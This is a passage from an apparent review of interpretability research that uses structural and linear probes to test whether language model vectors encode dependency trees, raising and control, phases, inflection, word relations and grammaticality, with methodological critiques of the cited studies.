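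They interpret the effect of varied heads as a limit on abstraction in language models, since a fully abstract representation of objects, for example, should not depend on which verbs they go with. The limit could equally lie in the probe. A single matrix has to bring each dependent close to all the heads it may have, and this may be harder when the heads' vectors point in many directions.

### A control model trained on shuffled text

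Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on the model trained on shuffled text, whose UUAS was only 9.3 per cent. The three predictors had an R² of only 0.195, the effect of mean distance almost vanished, and the other two effects changed sign. Multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries fell from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. They concluded that the patterns in the other models do not come from the treebank or the scoring method alone. They also suggested that ordinary models may recognise set phrases from fixed sequences of words, which shuffling destroys.

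The control is weaker than it appears because, if nearly every relation scores close to chance, the scores vary too little for distance and variety to predict them, even if both would matter in a model that does represent syntax. The ranking of rare relations is also unreliable when scores are this low. With 51 multiword links and a true score of 9 per cent, the standard error would be 4 points.

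Other probes recover much more from the same model, which was trained on shuffled text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues, who created the model, trained a linear parsing probe to choose each word's head. On the Penn Treebank, the probe was right for 57.2 per cent of words, compared with 66.5 per cent for a model trained on normal text. So the vectors can contain information from which a probe could work out the links between words even when the structural probe scores near chance. But the higher score doesn't show that the shuffled model learned grammar, because the same parsing probe scored 57.3 per cent on a model trained on words drawn at random, which could learn neither word order nor which words occur together.

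Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled model retains some word order. One reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. Shuffling a short sentence also often leaves some neighbouring words together by chance. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained a classifier to judge which of two words came first in a normal sentence, it was right 72 per cent of the time with the shuffled model's vectors, 80 per cent with the normal model's, and half the time with those of a model that had no information about position. They also trained a probe that scores pairs of words as possible links, and the shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between neighbours. The distance between linked words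 therefore does affect recovery from the shuffled model, even though the structural probe's scores barely vary with distance.

### How trees build up across layers

A relation may also score badly because the researcher probed the wrong layer. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes are more likely to recover longer links from later layers of BERT-base. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model builds a tree in a particular order. They distinguished links inside a phrase, such as those between a noun and its article or adjective, from links between the main verb and its direct dependents, which form the main structure of the clause.

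For each layer, they trained a structural probe on a weighted average of the vectors from all layers up to that one. They then calculated an expected layer for each group of links, which is the average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer adds to the group's UUAS. If the UUAS rose from 40 per cent at the input to 60 after layer 1 and 70 after layer 2, with no later gains, the expected layer would be (20 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 30, or about 1.3.

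They used 50,000 automatically parsed single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the skeleton of the clause had a higher expected layer than the links inside its phrases, for all four sentence patterns studied. They call this a bottom-up derivation. In GPT-2, the expected layers were close together, so phrases and skeleton seem to develop in parallel.

The order in BERT could partly reflect word distance. In "The old teacher praised a new student", the links inside the two noun phrases span 1.5 words on average, and the two links to the verb average 2. A model that connected nearby words first, whatever their relation, would also tend to complete the noun phrases before linking them to the verb. Comparing links of equal length would separate the effect of distance from that of the relation.

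Someya and colleagues also compared sentences in which BERT preferred the grammatical verb with sentences in which it did not, all with a noun between subject and verb. The skeleton formed unusually early when BERT-base failed and unusually late when BERT-large failed. They suggest there is a best range of layers for combining phrases into a clause. This suggestion needs a larger test, because the two models showed opposite patterns and BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17. The published error bars also show the variation between training runs of the probe, not between sentences.

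### What a low score can mean

A relation with a low score, such as the adverbial clause, may be absent from the vectors or present in a form that the probe cannot express. It may also be present in a form the probe can express, but training or the spanning tree may fail to recover it.

There are good reasons to suspect that the probe's training makes it miss links between distant words. Of the 435 pairs of words in a 30-word sentence, 190 are more than ten words apart. If two of the sentence's 29 links span that far, the other 188 distant pairs are at least two links apart in the tree. Placing distant words far apart therefore lowers the loss on nearly all of these pairs but produces large errors on the two that are linked. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention a related imbalance as a possible cause of their results, since links between neighbouring words dominate the training data.

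The spanning tree makes some links harder to recover than others, even when the predicted distances are equally accurate. Suppose a probe has found all but one of the links in a 20-word sentence. The last link has to join two groups of words, and the spanning tree uses the closest pair with one word in each group. If the missing link attaches an article, one group contains only the article, and there are 19 possible pairs. If it joins two ten-word clauses, there are 100 possible pairs, and the true pair must be closer than the 99 others.

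The relations with the highest scores usually attach a single word, such as *was* or *there*, whereas adverbial clauses and parataxis attach whole clauses. Clausal complements also attach whole clauses but have middling scores, so the number of competing pairs is not the full explanation. Adding the size of the attached phrase to Vigneaux and colleagues' formula would show how much phrase size contributes.

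Evidence from parsers suggests that word vectors contain more information about long links than structural probes recover. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) compares parsers with and without vectors from contextual language models. The vectors particularly helped a parser that builds its tree step by step, with gains concentrated on longer links and links near the root. The vectors must have supplied useful information about those links, but the parser also does substantial processing of its own, so the result does not show that the vectors encode this information as distances.

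A researcher can test whether the probe is at fault by keeping its map linear but training it differently, for example with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' parser-style loss or with extra weight on long links. If the UASL for adverbial clauses then rises on new sentences, the original training had missed a suitable linear map. If the score stays low but a probe that scores pairs of words directly does well, and much better than it does on context-free vectors, the relation is probably present in another form. Low scores on every probe would make it more likely that the model does not represent the relation at the layers tested.

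## Testing syntactic distinctions that the training trees leave out

A probe's score also depends on the annotation scheme, because its training trees reflect only one of several defensible analyses of each sentence. Most schemes give the same tree to some sentences that many linguists would give different structures. A researcher can still use a structural probe to look for such a distinction by comparing sentences in which the scheme puts the same number of links between two words, and checking whether the probe predicts the same distance between them in each sentence. If the predicted distances differ, something besides the annotated distance is affecting the result.

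### How the choice of scheme affects scores

Hewitt and Manning expected distances to be roughly the same whichever word of a pair a scheme treats as the head. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice matters by comparing Universal Dependencies with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant that treats many function words as heads. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies links *chased* directly to *room*. SUD links *chased* to *from* and *from* to *room*, and makes *has* the root. SUD trees are therefore taller. Over 13 treebanks, the longest path from the root averages 5.91 links in SUD and 4.20 in Universal Dependencies.

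Kulmizev and colleagues trained distance and depth probes on multilingual BERT and on ELMo models for 13 languages, using both Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) trees. They combined the two probes' outputs into directed trees and measured the percentage of words assigned the correct head. On BERT, scores were 3 percentage points higher with UD than with SUD at layer 7, and 4 points higher with a weighted average of all layers. UD's lead exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, while scores tended to be higher with SUD in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

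Full parsers learn both kinds of tree about equally well, scoring 89.9 per cent on Universal Dependencies and 89.6 on SUD. Tree height best predicted the gap in probe scores. The more height SUD added in a language, the larger the advantage of Universal Dependencies, with a correlation of 0.82. Structural probes tend to do worse on deeper links, so they may score higher on Universal Dependencies simply because its trees are flatter. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves favour that analysis.

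### Raising and control

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, built a test from distinctions that dependency trees miss. "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have the same dependency tree, in which *they* and *annoy* both attach to the first verb. But *they* refers to the people who want something in the second sentence, while *seemed* gives *they* no such role in the first.

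Generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, explains the difference with structure that is not visible in the words. With *seemed*, the subject starts out in the lower clause and moves up, which is called raising. With *wanted*, the lower clause has a silent subject that refers back to *they*, which is called control. On the view Kennedy adopts, the complement of *wanted* (the clause the verb selects) also has an extra layer at the top. If the vectors reflect this layer, *they* should be farther from the words of the lower clause after *wanted* than after *seemed*. The distance between *annoy* and *him*, which are both below the layer, should be the same after both verbs.

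Kennedy generated 33,120 sentences with six verbs of each kind and probed eight models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-1.5B, at each model's best layer. The probes had learned from Penn Treebank dependency trees. The averages leave out word pairs for which the predicted tree had the relevant links wrong:

| Word pair | Links in the tree | Distance with control | Distance with raising |
|---|---|---|---|
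| *They* and *annoy* | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| *They* and *to* | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| *They* and *him* | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| *Annoy* and *him* | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three differences are statistically significant when all the models are pooled. But the difference for *to* is significant in only two of the eight individual models. Kennedy knows of no theory of syntax that predicts this exception, and suspects that a word with so little meaning encodes structure differently.

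Kennedy also accepts that the cause could be semantic, because *wanted* gives its subject a role and *seemed* does not, but argues that syntax and meaning are hard to separate. A simpler explanation, which needs no hidden structure, is possible because raising verbs such as *tended* and *began* behave somewhat like auxiliaries. In "They might annoy him", *they* attaches directly to *annoy*, so it is one link closer to both *annoy* and *him* than in "They tended to annoy him". If a model's vectors for *tended to* are slightly similar to those for *might*, the probe will place *they* closer to the whole lower clause without changing the distance between *annoy* and *him*, which is the pattern in the table.

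Training a classifier on a distinction tests for it more directly. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify who is to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave" and "John told Mary to leave". Their best classifiers were right 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Unlike Kennedy's probes, however, these classifiers were given labels for the distinction.

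### Complements of different sizes

Kennedy's *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations* (2025) applied the same idea to questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". *What* is the object of the last verb in all three, so the two words are always one link apart. But the complement grows from a bare verb phrase in the first question to an infinitival clause in the second and a finite (tensed) clause in the third.

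With the probe for layer 16 of BERT-large, the distance between *what* and the last verb was clearly greater in finite clauses than in infinitival or bare ones. The difference between infinitival and bare clauses is less clear. If word distance enters Kennedy's fitted formula as a plain count, the predicted distance is greater in infinitival clauses than in bare ones only when more than about seven words intervene. Kennedy allows that BERT may have learned a difference between finite and non-finite clauses rather than a scale of clause sizes. The analysis also included only the 4,034 of 18,252 sentences in which the probe had linked *what* to the right verb.

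### What phase theory predicts

Chen and Chin used the same three kinds of question to look for phases in 13 newer models. In Chomsky's Minimalist Program, the grammar builds a sentence in stages, and once it completes a unit called a phase, later steps can reach only that unit's outer edge. A phase is either a verb phrase together with the position that introduces its subject, or a full clause of the kind that can begin with *that*.

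In all three questions, *what* starts as the object of *eat* and moves to the front, stopping at the edge of each phase on its way. It always has to leave the main verb's phase. An infinitival complement adds a phase around the lower verb, and a finite complement adds that phase and a full clause. (Linguists dispute whether the bare complement really contains no phase, as Chen and Chin acknowledge.)

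| Question | Phases that *what* leaves | Predicted distance, *what* to *him*/*he* | Predicted distance, *him*/*he* to *eat*/*ate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | Baseline | Baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | Greater | Greater |
| What did she think he ate? | 3 | Greatest | Smaller |

The predictions for *what* and the pronoun assume that each extra phase separates the two vectors further. Phase theory describes grammatical operations, not vectors, so for the pronoun and the lower verb Chen and Chin also assume phase-internal cohesion, meaning that words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors. In the infinitival question, the edge of the lower verb's phase runs between *him* and *eat*. In the finite question, the same edge separates *he* from *ate*, but a full clause also encloses both words, and Chen and Chin assume that its effect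 on their similarity outweighs the effect of the edge. The theory doesn't fix the relative strength of the two effects, so the account could also have accommodated a stronger edge effect, with *he* and *ate* farther apart than the baseline.

### Results in 13 models

Chen and Chin generated 1,000 triples of questions and measured the distance between the pronoun and the lower verb at every layer. In all 13 models, this distance was smaller than in the baseline for the finite question and larger for the infinitival one, each at most layers. The models' median changes in distance ranged from −0.10 to −0.29 for the finite question and from 0.08 to 0.31 for the infinitival one.

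In every model, *what* and the pronoun were farther apart in the finite question than in the other two, with median increases of 0.10 to 0.50 over the baseline. The infinitival increase was less reliable, and its median was near zero or slightly negative in three models. The effects are modest, since baseline distances are around 2 to 3.

Chen and Chin argue that simpler explanations cannot account for the probe distance between the pronoun and the lower verb. The two words are adjacent in both the bare and the finite question, so word distance cannot explain why their probe distance is smaller in the finite one. A rule that more structure always means more distance cannot explain it either. Word distance could, however, explain the increase in the infinitival question, because *to* stands between *him* and *eat*, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes are less likely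 to link words that are farther apart in the sentence.

The main verbs also differ between conditions, and verbs of thinking may affect the words after them differently from verbs of expecting, whatever the structure of the clause. Chen and Chin therefore repeated the comparison with one verb, *expect*, which allows both "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?". The infinitival pair was again farther apart than the finite pair in all 13 models, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39.

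This shows that the main verb's identity can't fully explain the order of the two conditions, but *to* still appears in only one of them. The reversal around the baseline also has less support with *expect*, where the median finite effect was negative in nine models and positive in four. Chen and Chin suggest that *expect* is a less typical verb for a finite complement. If so, the sign of the finite effect depends partly on the verb.

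### Whether the annotated distance stays fixed

The inference holds only if the annotated distances are the same in all three questions. Chen and Chin treat *him* as the subject of *eat* throughout, which puts the two words one link apart. To check, they parsed all 3,000 questions with the software library spaCy. The distance between the pronoun and the lower verb was constant in 98.8 per cent of the triples.

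But the probes were trained on Universal Dependencies trees, and spaCy uses a different scheme. Chen and Chin say that the two schemes agree on the relevant links, but the English guidelines for Universal Dependencies suggest otherwise. In their example "let you get a pet", *you* is the object of *let*, and *get* is a separate dependent of *let*. The guidelines label this second link *xcomp* and define it as a complement without its own subject, whose understood subject is normally the object of the higher clause. *Let* is one of Chen and Chin's bare-clause verbs. If *see* and *expect* follow the same pattern, *him* is two links from *eat*, by way of the main verb, whereas in "think he ate", *he* is the subject of *ate* and only one link from it.

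Counting the links under each analysis gives these distances:

| Word pair and analysis | see him eat | expect him to eat | think he ate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and lower verb, as Chen and Chin intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pronoun and lower verb, by the guidelines | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *What* and pronoun, as Chen and Chin intend | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *What* and pronoun, by the guidelines | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *What* and pronoun, if *what* attaches to the main verb | 2 | 2 | 3 |

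Under the guidelines, then, the probe's training target predicts that the pronoun and the lower verb will be closer in the finite question. Together with the effect of *to* on word distance, this explains the whole reversal without appealing to phases. Chen and Chin mention in a note that some linguists attach *him* to the main verb, and reply that it matters only that the distance is constant. But *he* in the finite question cannot attach to the main verb, so on this analysis the distance is not constant.

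The guidelines wrongly predict that *what* and the pronoun should be closer in the finite question, where they were in fact farther apart. This is weaker evidence for phases than it seems, because all 13 models process text from left to right. *What* is the first word, so its vector is the same in all three questions and cannot encode that it is the object of *eat*. Only the pronoun's vector can change the distance, and the model computes that vector before it reaches the lower verb too. At that point, the model might well treat *what* as the object of *see* or *think*. The distances for that mistaken tree, shown in the last row of the table, rise in the finite question, as observed.

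This alternative predicts no difference between the bare and infinitival questions for *what* and the pronoun, although most models showed a small one. It also predicts changes of a whole link, but the observed changes are a fraction of that, so the probe would have to reproduce the difference only partly.

### Swapping the main verb inside the model

Pronoun case and verb form also change with the clause, from the subject form *he* and the past tense *ate* to *him* and *eat*. Chen and Chin concede that comparing the questions cannot separate these differences from phases, so they use activation patching, in which they replace one of the model's internal vectors and measure the effect downstream.

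They ran a model on questions such as "What did she expect him to eat?" At an early layer, they replaced the vector for *expect* with the vector for *think* from the matching finite question, then let the model continue. The words of the question stayed the same. If the model treats the clause as finite after the swap, *what* and *him* should move apart, while *him* and *eat* should move closer. Putting an infinitival verb's vector into a finite question should have the opposite effect.

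All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models, and in 11 of the 13, at least one direction of the swap moved both pairs as predicted. Even if the two directions always mirrored each other, random signs would give all four correct in only about three models. The changes were typically 0.2 to 0.6, while swapping verbs of the same class mostly had much smaller effects, with no consistent sign. These figures are biased towards clear effects because, for each pair, Chen and Chin took the largest significant change from a narrow band of layers around the one where the original effect was strongest.

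In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, *what* and the pronoun moved the wrong way in both directions of the intervention. In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, putting a finite verb's vector into an infinitival question moved *him* and *eat* farther apart instead of closer together. Chen and Chin suggest that the effect in Qwen3-4B may depend more on surface features or length than on phases, and they have no general explanation for the exceptions.

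The patch changes neither case nor verb form, so it addresses the objection about them well. It also shows that the kind of main verb affects where the model places the later words, but not that phases are the reason. The vector for *think* carries whatever the model has learned about that verb, including that a following noun is usually the subject of another verb. Patching in that vector could make the model treat *him* as the subject of *eat* instead of the object of the main verb. According to the second and last rows of the link table, that would bring *him* closer to *eat* and move it farther from *what*, the same two changes that Chen and Chin predicted from phases.

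Kennedy's raising and control sentences test cohesion separately, because their trees stay the same. If *wanted* takes a full clause and *seemed* does not, *annoy* and *him* share one more phase after *wanted* and should be closer together. Kennedy found an average of 1.50 in both cases. The models were smaller, and the two words already share the lower verb's phase, so an outer phase may add little. But this is the only comparison here in which cohesion should have an effect while the annotated distance stays the same, and no effect was visible.

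Chen and Chin present cohesion as one possible account and the reversal as their firm finding. To decide between phases and attachment, a researcher would first need to check the distances against Universal Dependencies annotation, ideally by hand. Probing a model that reads in both directions would let the vector for *what* reflect the verb it belongs to. Pronoun case is easy to control even without patching, since three of Chen and Chin's seven embedded subjects, such as *the student*, have the same form in every question.

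## Testing properties other than dependency trees

The structural probes discussed so far all learned from dependency trees, but much of grammar and meaning does not take that form. Past tense is a property of a single verb, so one direction in the space may be enough to express it. "Part of" is a relation between two words, and grammaticality is a property of a whole sentence. Probes can fit some geometric forms much more easily than others, so a perfect score on one property can be weaker evidence than a modest score on another.

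### Inflection and lemmas

A word's inflection marks grammatical features such as tense and number, and its lemma is the dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed for both in six languages and 25 models, including BERT, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. At each layer they trained a linear probe, which scores each category with a weighted sum of the word vector's numbers, and a small neural network with one hidden layer.

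In BERT-base, the linear probe identified the inflection of 93.4 per cent of English words at the bottom of the network, 97.7 per cent in the middle and 95.1 per cent at the top. Accuracy in the other languages mostly stayed above 90 per cent, except in Turkish, where it was 80 to 90 per cent. Lemmas became harder to recover with depth, and accuracy in BERT-base fell from 85.8 to 50.7 per cent.

The bottom-layer vectors contain little or no context, so the probe must get most of its information about inflection from the word form, such as the ending *-ed*. The four-point gain in the middle layers is a better estimate of what the rest of the sentence adds, such as whether *walked* is a past tense or a participle.

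To see how much the probes had memorised, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same probes on those labels. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, was around 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most models and languages. For lemmas it was close to zero, so the probes learned arbitrary labels almost as well as they learned lemmas. This is unsurprising, because the word form nearly determines the lemma, and a probe can do well by memorising which forms go with which label.

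The linear probes were generally at least as selective as the neural networks. In Turkish, however, the neural networks were more selective for several language models, especially on lemmas. One possible reason is that when a model split a word into pieces, Li and Subramani represented the word by the vector of its last piece. In Turkish the last piece is often a suffix, so recovering the lemma from it may take more processing.

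The network's selectivity may be lower only because it was better at memorising the random labels, not because it found less. On lemmas, its accuracy was slightly higher than the linear probe's. The results are good evidence that a linear map is enough for inflection, but little evidence of how models encode lemmas.

Li and Subramani also shifted word vectors along the difference between two categories' average vectors, for example from *-ed* forms towards *-ing* forms. In most models, this changed the linear probe's prediction at least 98 per cent of the time. But they tested the effect only on the probe, which classifies words using those same directions, so a large enough shift would change its prediction whether or not the language model uses them.

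### Relations between two words

Pairs such as *walk* and *walked* or *wheel* and *car* stand in relations that hold whatever the sentence. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, call a relation linearly encoded if there are two matrices L and R such that, for words with vectors a and b,

La + Rb = 0

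exactly when the words are related. This is more flexible than a structural probe, which has to apply the same matrix to both words.

The study extended BATS, a collection of word pairs for 40 relations, to at least 100 pairs per relation. It ran each word through RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two relatives of BERT, without a surrounding sentence. For comparison, it also used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. For each relation, it looked for matrices L and R that make La + Rb as short as possible for the related pairs while keeping its squared length at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. The error is the average squared length over the related pairs. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 means that this average equals the minimum allowed for unrelated pairs.

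| Relations | Example | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | *walk*, *walked* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational | *teach*, *teacher* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | *India*, *Hindi* | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic | *wheel*, *car* | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that models encode one-to-one relations almost perfectly, and one-to-many and many-to-many relations less well. Two calculations suggest that this difference comes more from the method than from the models.

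The equation itself rules out most many-to-many relations. An engine is part of a car, and a wheel is part of a car and of a bicycle. If the equation holds for all three pairs, then

L(engine) = −R(car) = L(wheel) = −R(bicycle)

and so L(engine) + R(bicycle) = 0, which makes an engine part of a bicycle. In general, the equation can only describe a relation that sorts words into separate groups, with every first word in a group related to every second word in it. One-to-one and one-to-many relations meet this condition, and part–whole does not, whatever model supplies the vectors.

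The same argument gives the smallest error that these four pairs allow. The value of La + Rb for *engine* and *bicycle* equals the value for *engine* and *car*, minus the value for *wheel* and *car*, plus the value for *wheel* and *bicycle*. If the result must have a length of at least 1, the error is smallest when each of the three related pairs has a length of 1/3, which makes the average error 1/9, or 0.11. A real relation contains many overlapping patterns like this, which can force the error higher. The part–whole relation had errors of 1.11 to 1.30, compared with 0.32 to 0.33 for a relation between opposites, which has fewer many-to-many pairs.

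The paper describes all the inflectional and derivational relations as one-to-one, but its counts are consistent with a derivational relation that pairs 101 words with 202 others, two for each. That relation still had no error, as expected from the argument, because a one-to-many relation never forces a fourth pair.

The probe can map every related pair to zero because there are fewer related pairs than dimensions. Two concatenated GloVe vectors have 600 dimensions, and two RoBERTa vectors have more. Each derivational relation has 101 to 202 related pairs, which span at most 202 dimensions. A matrix that keeps only the remaining dimensions maps all of these pairs to exactly zero. The unrelated pairs then need only a nonzero component in the dimensions it keeps, because scaling up the matrix will make them long enough. For a one-to-one relation with about 100 pairs, random vectors would almost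 certainly pass the test too.

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues gave random vectors to any words missing from GloVe's vocabulary, and GloVe's error was still zero. They do not report a test on held-out word pairs, which would show whether the vectors encode the relation or the matrices have merely fitted a list of pairs. The lexicographic relations average 965 pairs, more than the 600 dimensions of a GloVe pair, so they would have been harder to fit even without the many-to-many problem. Without a held-out test, neither the zero errors nor the high ones are good evidence about language models.

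### Word hierarchies and word order

In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) trained probes to predict distances and depths, as the original probe did, but took them from structures other than dependency trees. One was WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, with general terms such as *animal* above specific ones such as *dog*. Another was the position of each word in the sentence. They used randomly generated trees as a control.

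Their probe splits its linear map into a rotation and a stretch along each axis. Any matrix amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation, but the final rotation changes no distances or lengths, so the probe can drop it. Several tasks can then share one rotation and differ only in how much they stretch each axis. A dimension has no effect on a task if its stretching factor for that task is zero, so we can count the dimensions that two tasks have in common.

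They trained the probes on every layer of BERT-large with sentences from the English Web Treebank. The table shows the rank correlations at the best layer when each task has its own probe:

| Structure | Depth correlation | Distance correlation | Dimensions used for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency tree | 0.86 | 0.84 | 189 |
| WordNet hierarchy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 263 |
| Position in the sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 98 |
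| Random trees (on the training data) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 399 |

The result for position is mainly a check that the method works, since BERT adds a position vector to each word at the input. One dimension is enough to rank word distances correctly, because if the words are evenly spaced along a line, their squared distances have the same order as their word distances.

The WordNet scores are harder to interpret. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each noun and verb by its lemma, so *dog* has the same place in the hierarchy wherever it occurs. A probe could therefore do well on new sentences by memorizing where each common word belongs. The random trees do not rule this out, because a word's place in them presumably changes from sentence to sentence, so the probe could not memorize it. Testing the probe on nouns that never occur in its training sentences would show whether the vectors themselves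 reflect the hierarchy.

When all the tasks shared one rotation at layer 16, the probe used 126 dimensions for dependency distances and 131 for WordNet distances, with no overlap. Two random selections of this size from BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions would share about 16. The probe used 70 dimensions for position, and 23 of these were also used for dependency distances, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute this overlap to the fact that the relative position of words often indicates which ones are linked.

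This is better evidence of separate subspaces than Coenen and colleagues had for syntax and word senses, because here the probes for both tasks share one set of axes. But with a shared rotation, two tasks can only use the same axis or perpendicular ones, so the probe cannot represent subspaces that meet at other angles. Sharing the rotation among all the tasks lowered the correlation by only about 0.01 on dependency and on WordNet distances, which suggests that separate, perpendicular subspaces are at least a close fit. In BERT's top layer, the separation almost disappears.

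A penalty on the number of dimensions reduced the dependency depth probe to one dimension, and the probe still reached a correlation of 0.82. That fits the earlier calculation that one dimension can represent depth exactly.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained an ordinary structural probe on layer 15 of BERT-large, using web text and Universal Dependencies. It recovered 82.3 per cent of the links, almost the same as the 82.5 per cent Hewitt and Manning found with a different corpus and annotation scheme. The change of corpus and annotation may therefore explain less of the low scores in Chen and Chin's 13 newer models than the comparison with GPT-2 suggested.

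### Grammaticality as a single direction

Grammaticality is a property of whole sentences, and the simplest geometric form it could take is a direction along which grammatical sentences lie farther out than ungrammatical ones. Two papers from 2026 looked for such a direction in the vector of each sentence's last token, usually its final punctuation mark. All the models they tested process text from left to right, so this vector can reflect the entire sentence.

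In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) computed a direction θ by subtracting the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average vector of grammatical ones. They classified a new sentence as grammatical if θ·x was positive, where x is the sentence's vector measured from the overall mean. They fitted θ on 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 parts of BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

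Li and Kim counted a test as successful if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the gap was at least five percentage points. Across the 25 models, the share of successful tests ranged from 13 per cent in the smallest, Pythia-14M, to 94 per cent in Qwen3-14B. However, a test could succeed without high accuracy. In the five models with the strongest signals, English accuracy averaged about 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

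The transfer results are more impressive than the accuracy. A direction fitted on one type of violation usually worked on others, and excluding tests between violations of the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. The signal was present at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical but absent at the word before it.

Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, so the direction might track probability rather than grammaticality. To check, Li and Kim fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy did not fall by more than 3.2 points in any model. When they fitted it on plausible sentences and tested it on implausible ones, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points.

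The direction is not entirely specific to grammar. Of the directions fitted on grammatical contrasts, 56 per cent also succeeded on other grammatical contrasts, and 11 per cent succeeded on contrasts of plausibility, truth and similar properties. Li and Kim therefore removed the part of θ along the directions for these other properties, and the scores hardly changed. When they removed the part along the average of other grammaticality directions, accuracy fell to chance, as expected if the different violations largely share one direction.

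Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to distinguish sentences from corrupted copies, without using human judgments. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and corrupted each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. On BLiMP, in six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe scored a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one in 71 to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 58 to 62 per cent for the models' own sentence probabilities, adjusted for length. On pairs that differed only in plausibility, probability did better than the probe, as one would hope if the probe measures grammar.

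Both papers found some transfer from English to other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, Wang and colleagues' English classifier separated good from bad sentences in 65 to 83 per cent of cases in six other languages, again better than probability. Classifiers trained on other languages transferred less well. Li and Kim found that the English direction worked nearly as well in other languages for the Llama models but much worse for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so not all language models have a direction that is shared across languages.

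A direction of this kind shows that the model detects a violation, but not how it represents the structure that the sentence violates. Li and Kim acknowledge that nobody has connected the two, and suggest checking whether probes for syntactic structure fail on sentences on the ungrammatical side.

### Binding, ellipsis and scope

BLiMP includes sentences that test binding (which noun a word such as *herself* can refer to), ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies) and the use of quantifiers such as *every*. For each category, Wang and colleagues again report how often the grammatical sentence scores higher. Their classifier did well on agreement between determiners and nouns, at 81 to 97 per cent, and reached 65 to 77 per cent on binding, 63 to 69 on ellipsis and 63 to 70 on quantifiers.

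The lower scores for binding, ellipsis and scope come from acceptability tests, in which the classifier sorts whole sentences. It does not have to identify which noun *herself* refers to or which words are missing, so the scores do not show that these properties are hard to recover with a linear probe. There seems to be no direct geometric test of any of the three.

A probe could test binding by checking whether *herself* lies closer to its antecedent than to other nouns. Ellipsis is harder to test because the missing verb in "Mary left and John did too" has no vector of its own. A researcher would have to look for it in the vector of a word that is present, for example by comparing *did* with *left*. Quantifier scope is also difficult to test. "A doctor examined every patient" can be about one doctor or several, but a model computes the same vectors for the same text, so the sentence would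 need a preceding context that shows which is meant.

### Phrases

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) uses linear classifiers to look for phrase-structure trees. One classifier takes the combined vectors of two words and predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both. In "The cat chased the mouse", that phrase is a noun phrase for *The* and *cat*, a verb phrase for *chased* and *mouse*, and the whole sentence for *cat* and *chased*. Another classifier predicts whether a word begins a phrase, ends one, is inside one or forms one alone. Together, these predictions are enough to build a complete tree.

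A linear classifier can test whether phrase labels are linearly accessible, but not whether distances between word vectors match the phrase-structure tree. A structural probe could test the distances, since the words of any such tree can be assigned vectors whose squared distances equal the number of links between the words in the tree. In *The cat chased the mouse*, *The* and *cat* are 2 links apart, *chased* and *mouse* are 3 apart, and *cat* and *chased* are 4 apart. Given exact distances, standard methods for reconstructing a tree from its leaves would recover how the words group into phrases. Identifying the type of each phrase would still require a classifier.

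### Graphs of meaning

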